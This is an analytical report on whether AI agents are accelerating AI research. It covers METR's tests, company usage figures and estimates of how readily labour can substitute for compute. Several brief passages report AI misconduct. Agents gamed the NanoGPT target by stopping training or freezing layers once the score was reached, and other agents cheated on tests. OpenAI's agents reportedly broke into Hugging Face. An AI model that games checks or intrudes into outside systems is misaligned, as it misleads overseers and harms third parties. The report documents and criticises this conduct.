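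The maintainer of the speedrun reviewed what Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found and judged about 70 per cent of the ideas good enough to accept. Those acceptable ideas accounted for about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way to load data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying how long each step took. But GPT-5.5 also produced about 650 variants of the program, largely by changing the same few settings, and the maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". People's contributions more often included changes that would help with other models.

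NanoGPT is a small test case. In an earlier note, METR (2026) points out that it has 124 million parameters, and that methods for models with more than 100 billion may be very different. The models may also have seen speedrun ideas in their training data, which would make them look better than they are. But record 78 already included some improvements found by AI, so the agents had fewer easy ones left to find. Both leading models in the test also predate GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may have narrowed since.

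The speedrun also covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. METR suggests that PostTrainBench, a benchmark for the later stages, could help cover another part of AI development.

### Why a second run buys less

If $3,300 worth of agents does as well as a person with the same budget, it seems that a company could run them three times and get three times the gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this does not work. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, though slowly. Agents pick quickly but can reach only the lowest ones, a share λ of the total. The share of apples left on the tree is

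λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples per dollar. Both people and agents reduce the first term, the low apples. Only people reduce the second.

The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose that agents can reach half the apples and find them ten times as fast as people per dollar. Suppose also that $100,000 spent on people alone would find 63 per cent of all the apples (so r_H is 1 when spending is in units of $100,000). The first $22,000 spent on agents finds 44 per cent of the apples, which would cost $59,000 with people. Another $22,000 on agents finds only 5 per cent more, because few low apples remain. The same money spent on people at that point would find 11 per cent. The company should therefore stop paying for agents after the first $22,000 and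 spend the rest on people. In general, the point to stop is

x_A = (1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) ÷ ((1 − λ)r_H)]

Suppose lab B spends $22,000 on agents and lab A, which has ten times the computing power, spends $220,000 on the same agents. Lab A finds 50 per cent of the apples and lab B finds 44 per cent, so ten times the spending produces about 1.1 times the gain. The earlier formula for two rival labs gave 2.2 times the research for ten times as many agents with the same experimental compute.

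If a better model could reach 70 per cent of the apples, it would find more than any number of copies of the old model could, which is another reason to use spare chips for training. If this picture is roughly right, progress from agents should jump with each new model, although frequent releases might make the trend look smooth.

Cunningham and Shetty collect some evidence for this pattern. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, left an agent working for about two days to improve the training of a small language model. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, which cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11 per cent. The improvements included adjusted constants and even changes to the random starting point. Karpathy had missed them, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research. The mathematician Terence Tao has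 described a similar pattern on Erdős problems, where AI solved the easiest and left hundreds of others unsolved.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, as of March 2026, agents were worth between a week and a month of professional work on problems like these, based on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence. Running the agents a second time would not add another week or month.

The model may underestimate the benefit of extra spending. It assumes that people's discoveries do not create new easy improvements for agents, though a new training method usually comes with settings that need tuning. It also assumes a fixed ceiling on agents' gains, but on NanoGPT, the newer AI models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, by roughly the same amount with each doubling. That is still a poor return on ten times the chips, since a tenfold increase is only a little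 more than three doublings.

Data from other tasks also suggest that when agents can do a task at all, they do it cheaply. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used METR's data to compare what agents and people cost when they completed the same task. The ratio of agent cost to human cost has not risen across successive models, each measured at the limit of its ability, and it is no higher for long tasks than for short ones. Capping the agents' spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth of time horizons, which still doubled about every three months. This suggests that agents completed longer tasks mainly because the models improved, and that a richer company's larger budget would have made little difference on these tests.

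Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, warns that spending is a poor guide to what agents contribute. A company that spends sensibly keeps paying for agents until the last dollar produces one dollar of value. At that point, the ratio of total spending to total value equals the elasticity of value with respect to spending. If the elasticity is 0.2, for example, a company that spends $1 million on agents gets $5 million of value from them. It would gain little from spending more, because if the elasticity stayed at 0.2, ten times the spending would produce only 1.6 times the value.

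### Passing a test and producing usable work

These tests all favour agents somewhat, because programs score most of the tasks and developers train models on problems that programs can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

In March 2026, Parker Whitfill and colleagues at METR asked maintainers of public software projects to review solutions written by recent AI agents. The solutions were for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in such projects. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. The agents might do better with feedback or better instructions, as a human programmer would.

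Some agents also find ways to score well without doing what the test intends. METR therefore uses language models and human reviewers to search its time-horizon runs for cheating. In the NanoGPT test, Opus 4.8 stopped training as soon as the model touched the target score, and GPT-5.5 froze part of the model when it came within a thousandth of the target. The maintainer thought the second idea had some merit, but rejected both because they fitted this target too closely. Such tricks waste the computing power used to find them, and a company that automates research without careful checks may not notice.

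An improvement on research benchmarks might also be real but narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help optimise AI systems from those needed for other valuable work, and point out that the first could improve quickly without the second. Even within AI research, agents might get better at speeding up programs without getting better at choosing what to study.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, argues that METR's chart greatly overestimates what AI can do in real research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents finished only 46 per cent of such tasks without help, by the company's own figures, while the latest METR tests put the horizon at about a week. METR has never claimed that the two figures should match. Its tasks are tidier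 than real work, and its testers needed extra time because they did not know the projects, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take a newcomer days.

Tests of agents working alone also leave out people who use AI as they work. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to save them time, but they took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use it.

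The AI tools in that trial are now far out of date, and later evidence suggests that AI increases productivity. METR cites more recent self-reports of roughly doubled productivity, but advises great caution because people may misjudge their own speed, as the developers in the trial did. METR still considers comparing researchers with and without AI the ideal test, but has found such experiments very difficult to run accurately.

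## What AI companies record about their own research

Trials that compare researchers with and without AI are hard to run, but AI companies have a great deal of data on researchers who use it every day. OpenAI and Anthropic published some of this data in 2026. Most of the figures describe activity, such as how long agents run, what their tokens cost and how much code they write. There is much less data on how much faster a company's models improve when its researchers have more agents, which would be more useful to a company deciding how to use its chips.

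### How much work the agents do

OpenAI measures its agents' work in agent-workdays. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so eight agents that each run for an hour make one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, its agents' total running time was less than the time its people worked.

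Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that by October each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. For someone who works five days a week, this comes to about 8 per working day. At peak times, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once and over a tenth ran at least 16, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

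eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may spend an hour on something that a person would do in ten minutes, or on an attempt that someone then throws away. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

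A second measure is what the agents' tokens would cost at list prices, which are what outside customers pay.

| Agent use per researcher per day, at list prices | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

The October median is twice the cost of a junior researcher's eight-hour day at METR's rate of $150 an hour, although OpenAI's own costs are probably below list price. Researchers at the 90th percentile use nearly ten times as much as the median. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a few users seemed comfortable with many agents, while most used them more sparingly and hesitantly. The spending figures alone don't show whether heavy users also produce much more research than their colleagues, which would be some evidence that extra inference compute increases research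 output.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median research employee used its coding agent, Codex, 56 times as much in June 2026 as in November 2025. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports a 124-fold rise since December for the typical research employee. These increases are less impressive than they sound because they start from a very low base, with the median researcher using agents only modestly at the beginning of the year. Neither figure shows what share of OpenAI's research compute runs agents rather than experiments, which would be better evidence of how much the company values each.

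### The tasks that agents finish

On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a goal that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set in October 2025. OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

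The definition does not include a success rate, so a system could meet it and still fail most long tasks. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, reports the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. Task length is an estimate of how long a person would need. The share rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

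These rates are estimates. For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each attempt had succeeded, and excluded attempts whose outcome was unclear. If agents failed more often in the unclear cases, the true rates were lower. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. They may have learned to delegate tasks that agents do well, which would raise the success rate even if the models stayed the same. They may also have started to delegate harder tasks, which would hide some of the models' improvement.

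Naam reads the same data much less favourably, largely because he measures the length of tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. By his calculation, those tasks take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which has published a similar chart. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Projections from METR's tests and the models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly between June and October than these projections imply.

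OpenAI's success rates and Naam's 16 minutes are consistent. The curve METR fits to its own tests, described earlier, gives a rough conversion if tasks of two to four hours count as three hours and tasks of four to eight hours as six.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50 per cent success (calculated) | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
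| Task length at 80 per cent success (calculated) | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The task length at 50 per cent success grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the length at 80 per cent success hardly changed. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks, but by this estimate they still fail a fifth of tasks that take a person a quarter of an hour. The estimate in the bottom row is less certain because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those the percentages describe.

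Part of the gap exists because METR uses newcomers to time its tasks. Naam cites an estimate that an expert could be up to ten times as fast. That still leaves a gap of about threefold at OpenAI.

The value of additional chips depends partly on how reliable AI agents are, because people have to check the agents' work. TechRadar reports that tasks that look finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct. A researcher who already spends much of the day checking the work of four agents may gain little from having enough chips to run forty.

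Success also depends heavily on the kind of work.

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

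The rate is lowest for code that runs finished models. Improving this code would let the same chips run more agents, so OpenAI's agents are weakest at one of the tasks that would most increase their number. Task length may explain some of the difference, since answering a question is usually quicker than rewriting a serving system.

People also still come up with most of the important ideas. Researchers who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November, some of these researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had found key insights, and another said his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas for both models.

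### Code and research at Anthropic

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its merged code (code accepted into the company's own software) that Claude writes, which it put at over 80 per cent in May 2026. Life.ru's *ИИ начал помогать создавать собственных преемников*, which covers an amendment to the company's share filing on 2 November, gives more than 90 per cent for September. Anthropic also says its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

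The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of the share of research it does. A researcher may spend a week deciding what a program should do and an hour getting Claude to write it. In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure of research, reporting that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. This work is at AL4 on the AL0 to AL5 scale described earlier, which means people still supervise it. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a model might overrate work that resembles its own.

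The choice between these two shares greatly affects the result of Tadepalli's model. The limit on research capacity is about 370 times the staff's own if agents can do 90 per cent of the tasks, but only 2.2 times if they can do 26 per cent. Neither of Anthropic's figures exactly measures the share of tasks that agents can do, since Claude can help with tasks that it does not lead. But using the share of code in the model would greatly overestimate what more agents could achieve.

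### Why more activity may not mean more research

The eightfold increase in code does not show that Anthropic's engineers get eight times as much done. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate researchers' speed-up from their code, and says that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. One reply to his post explains part of the difficulty. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the number of projects. If they produce eight times as much code, much of it must be code that nobody would have thought worth writing before. Another reply describes a team that now tests more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as it used to.

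The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research than the amount of code. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI links this to the use of Codex, but adds that its available computing power also grew significantly over the period. Outsiders cannot separate the two effects without knowing how much computing power each experiment used. For example, if computing power per researcher had doubled and experiments had stayed the same size, researchers could have run twice as many without help from agents.

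Safety measures also disrupted the record in 2026. On 20 July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. Its use of computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, fell sharply, and some capacity went unused for a while. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra further, and the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by another 59 per cent in a week. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall.

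Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the delay. Such delays may slow progress in ways that counts of tokens and experiments do not capture.

The best measure of output that OpenAI reports is an internal capability index modelled on the ECI. It has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI measures 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 1.17 times Epoch AI's, and even that difference may come from the different tests and periods used. Agent running time per researcher rose 11-fold in five months. The index may lag, because a model released in November contains many months of earlier work, but so far it shows no sign that research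 has sped up nearly as much as the use of agents has.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report, with a central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

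METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, until the end of October. It reviewed test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staff, and held about 15 interviews. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free tokens. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

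The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The result also depends on which models METR includes. With models from all developers, it gets 1.4 instead of 1.9. METR says the scores of Anthropic's older models may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Naam thinks that much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with the frontier. Unreleased models also affect the result. The technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an estimate of 1.7 without the newest internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the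 blogger thezvi accepts that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

METR adds that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. This evidence makes an acceleration at Anthropic likely, but its size is very uncertain.

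The cause of the acceleration matters more for the value of computing power. METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. It guesses that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI in research, mostly by people working with assistants rather than by agents working alone. It also guesses that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

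These findings may be compatible, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, while Anthropic's assistants run on inference compute. If the assistants caused most of the acceleration, then it depended partly on computing power. METR saw what Anthropic spends on running agents, but the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks the data needed to calculate the progress made per dollar. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

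It is therefore hard to tell whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold, which counts only progress caused by AI. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is below the threshold of two, but the difference is well within the range of error. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

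Anthropic has not declared the threshold crossed, but it admits in its share filing that it has noticed past accelerations only after they happened. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes would show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping the causes secret, as he acknowledged.

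### What researchers say about their own speed

Researchers' own estimates vary much more than the index does. People who answered a METR survey earlier in 2026 estimated their speed-up from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4 times. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That was double the figure they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

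METR considers the October polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic survey in May, METR (2026) criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. A few very large answers can also distort an average. A LessWrong comment by wunan describes one Anthropic report in which heavy users gave a median speed-up of 2 times but a mean of over 3.

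A company's research could speed up only modestly even if its employees became much more productive. If everyone in the first worked example became 12 times as productive and experimental compute stayed the same, research would go 2.3 times as fast (12^(1/3)). With the lower labour elasticity of 0.1, it would go 1.3 times as fast. So even if the October polls were accurate, they would not contradict METR's estimate.

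OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what their team would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 per cent of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. This is a better question than asking people how fast they would work without AI, because they may find it easier to compare two losses.

If 60 people with agents are as useful as 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is far below 12 and within the range in METR's survey.

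The two answers together also give a rough idea of how much computing power matters. If R = L^(1 − e) × E^e, where e is the elasticity of computing power, and the two losses are equally bad, then

0.6^(1 − e) = 0.7^e

which gives an e of about 0.59, close to the two thirds in the worked example. Research with agents would then go about 1.2 times as fast as research without them.

The answers suggest that OpenAI's researchers consider a given percentage of their computing power more valuable than the same percentage of their colleagues, though they value both highly. However, two hypothetical questions are limited evidence for this. The medians may come from different people, and three months is too short to feel the full effect of losing colleagues or chips. Teams may also have more computing power than they can use well for so short a time.

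### Measurements that would help

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies report how they divide their computing power. It also suggests tracking how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes on capital rather than people. If agents were replacing labour, all three should change. Regular figures from several companies would be harder to misread than one company's count of tokens.

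The companies could easily fill some of the gaps in the current data. OpenAI could test each new model on the same set of past tasks, so that changes in what researchers delegate would no longer affect the success rate. It could also report how much computing power each experiment used, along with the number of experiments. Anthropic could test the 26 per cent figure by having outsiders rate a sample of its projects without seeing Claude's ratings.

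Outside access would help most with questions where companies benefit from a particular answer. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. METR's work at Anthropic went further than any published figures, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on most of the evidence. If a second independent group analysed the same data separately, the public could better judge how much the conclusions depend on interpretation, without Anthropic having to publish its methods.

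A company would have to vary its teams' computing power to learn what it gains from extra chips, which none of these measurements would reveal. It could give randomly chosen teams several times the usual budget for agents, give others several times the usual computing power for experiments, and leave the rest unchanged. After some months, reviewers who did not know which team had received what could compare the results. The large differences in spending between OpenAI's researchers suggest that the company could afford such a trial. However, teams share discoveries, so a good idea from one group would soon help the others and make the effect of the extra computing power harder to measure.

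## Whether research labour can replace computing power

Until a company runs such a trial, the best evidence on how far labour can replace chips is how AI companies have combined the two. The answer matters most to a lab with few chips. If labour can replace experiments, that lab can catch up by hiring more people or running agents more cheaply. Otherwise, a rival with more experimental compute keeps its lead even when both labs have all the labour they want.

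In the constant-elasticity formula used earlier to compare labs A and B, the value of A's extra compute depends on how easily research labour can replace it. Suppose both labs have 100 times today's research labour, and A has ten times B's experimental compute. If the elasticity of substitution is 2.6, A does only 1.3 times as much research as B. If it is about 0.7, A does 6 times as much, and if it is zero, 10 times as much. The one study of AI companies produced estimates near both ends of this range.

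### Where research computing goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. About a tenth of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs of various sizes, basic research, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

The estimate is rough. The total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research in 2024 and $5 billion in total. It also had to estimate the cost of each training run. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, which gives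 a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even at the high end, most of the $5 billion would have gone on something other than GPT-4.5's final run.

The pattern is similar at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they went public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. The MiniMax estimate depends heavily on the cost of training one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar split for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

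Chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to debug, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

A company that learns which ideas worked at the leading labs can skip many experiments that failed there. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax seems to, but it is unclear whether Z.ai does, and three companies are too few to test the idea.

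To judge how easily labour can replace chips, we need to see how companies respond when prices change. Spending in a single year isn't enough, because a company might spend most of its budget on experiments either because labour can't substitute for them or because chips are cheap compared with people.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used this approach. When chips become cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. If companies get their research at the lowest possible cost, then

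ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

where E is experimental compute, L is the number of staff, w is the average wage, r is the price of computing power, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages double relative to the price of computing power, computing power per employee quadruples when σ is 2, but rises only 1.4-fold when σ is 0.5.

The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI supplied no research labour in this period, and they allow for fixed differences in productivity between companies.

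They fitted two versions of the model. In the compute version, research needs labour and computing power, and the size of the largest models makes no difference. This gives a σ of 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes. In the frontier-experiments version, research needs labour and experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The number of these experiments is roughly E/T, where T is training compute. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, so the estimate is best read as zero or slightly above, which means extra labour is nearly useless without extra experiments.

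Whitfill and Wu's standard errors, which allow for mistakes in the data, imply 95 per cent intervals of roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the compute version and −0.9 to 0.7 for the frontier-experiments version. The top of the second interval is close to the American manufacturing figure used earlier.

The same history can support both answers. Suppose that over some period computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest training runs become 100 times larger, and a lab with a constant staff uses 100 times as much experimental compute. In the compute version, a tenfold change in relative prices led to a hundredfold change in computing power per employee, so σ is 2. In the frontier-experiments version, each experiment is 100 times larger and therefore ten times more expensive relative to wages, yet the lab still runs as many per employee as before. The lab did not replace any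 experiments with labour, so σ is zero.

The result therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the compute version were right, adding training compute to the calculation should not change the estimate, but doing so changes the estimate completely. However, they have better data for the compute version.

### Problems with the estimates

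The data on experimental compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI's later estimate suggests that OpenAI's research compute that year cost closer to nine times as much as its final training runs. This error does no harm if the true ratio stayed the same, because it changes only the constant in the equation.

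The ratio has probably not stayed constant, however. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5's final training run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's. Similar changes before 2024 would affect both versions of the estimate, especially the one based on frontier experiments. With a fixed ratio, each company can run the same number of frontier experiments every year, so only headcount varies. The estimate then reflects whether, for a given size of training run, companies had fewer staff when labour was expensive relative to chips. Whitfill and Wu admit that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

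The estimates of wages and chip prices also involve guesswork. DeepMind's accounts give its spending on staff for most years, and OpenAI's do so for three, but the other wages come from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu used rental prices for chips and guessed which chip models each company had. They recalculated σ in several ways to see how much such choices affect it.

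| Data or method | σ, compute version | σ, frontier-experiments version |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of chip prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the frontier-experiments column, but a σ of 0.89 in the other column means that labour and computing power are complements. With the same experimental compute and 100 times the labour, research would go 35 times as fast if σ were 2.58 and 7 times as fast if it were 0.89. The conclusion that labour can easily replace chips therefore depends on how one calculates the price of a chip.

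The last row addresses the possibility that when researchers become more productive, companies pay them more and also give them more chips, even if nobody is replacing people with chips. Whitfill and Wu used only the part of the change in relative prices that follows local wages for skilled workers, since AI research is unlikely to have caused changes in those wages. The estimates hardly changed. This method does not correct for other steady trends over the decade, such as the growth of training runs, which accounts for much of the variation in the data. With only four companies, the intervals also probably understate the uncertainty.

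Automation would also take companies far outside the range of the data. Computing power per employee rose over the period, so the data mostly cover what happens when chips become more plentiful relative to labour. Agents would make labour more plentiful relative to chips, perhaps by a factor of thousands. There are signs that this is starting. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The study's σ may not hold when the ratio shifts in this direction. The model also treats every hour of labour as equal, so it can't be used to estimate what smarter or faster researchers would achieve.

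Whitfill and Wu advise caution about their own results. In a paper with Cunningham and colleagues, they write that it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute. For now, Whitfill and Wu's study mainly shows which question matters. Tadepalli accepts that experimental compute could be a bottleneck but leaves it out of his model, so he may overestimate the gains from automating more tasks.

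### Improvements that need large models

A lab short of chips may also be unable to benefit from its own discoveries if they save computing power mainly in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reconstructs the improvement in training methods for language models up to 2023 and attributes 88 per cent of it, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that save computing power mainly in large runs.

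The more important advance was the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better way to divide extra computing power between model size and training data. A rule from 2020 put most of it into making the model bigger, while the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increases both equally.

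At the scale of 2023 training runs, all the changes together reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 3,360. In a very small run of 10¹⁶ calculations, the factor could be as low as 20. Ten years of chip improvement at the pace of Moore's law gives a factor of 32, so for tiny models, better chips may have helped more than better methods.

These figures are extrapolated a long way. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a quarter of NanoGPT's size, and the researchers extended the trends they found to runs of about 10²² calculations. When they varied the gap between the two trends by 25 per cent, the two changes still accounted for most of the progress. But they didn't test the effect of better training data, which may have mattered a lot, or of reinforcement learning since 2023.

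If the extrapolation is roughly right, a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would need longer to catch up than the seven months to two years calculated earlier, even if it knew all the leader's methods.

### What small experiments can show

Discovering the Transformer took little computing power. Barnett (2025) notes in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. A small lab could have made the discovery, although most of the benefit went to labs that later trained much larger models.

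Barnett examined 36 pretraining improvements used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computing power used for the experiments in the original paper. About half needed no more computing power than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine of the 36 used almost no computing power, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and need no long training run to show that they work. Some of these nine still require many chips for a short time. One method for dividing a model among many chips required hardware about 20 times as fast as that used for a typical efficiency improvement such as FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step of the Transformer.

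Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods dramatically. His figures leave out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each idea, and most of the later work to confirm that the idea still helps in large models. Since final training runs take only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, the omitted experiments could account for most of the computing power used. But researchers with fewer chips would probably waste less of it, by running smaller tests and stopping unpromising ones sooner.

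The computing power used in experiments rose 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4) among the improvements that used a significant amount. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, according to the estimate used in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. At these rates, experiments become about 100 times as large in five years, and training runs more than 1,000 times as large.

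This suggests that the truth lies between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. Experiments have to grow as models do, contrary to the compute version, but apparently more slowly than the frontier-experiments version assumes. The evidence is indirect. Researchers may have run larger experiments only because they had more chips, and the confirmation that Barnett leaves out may have grown faster.

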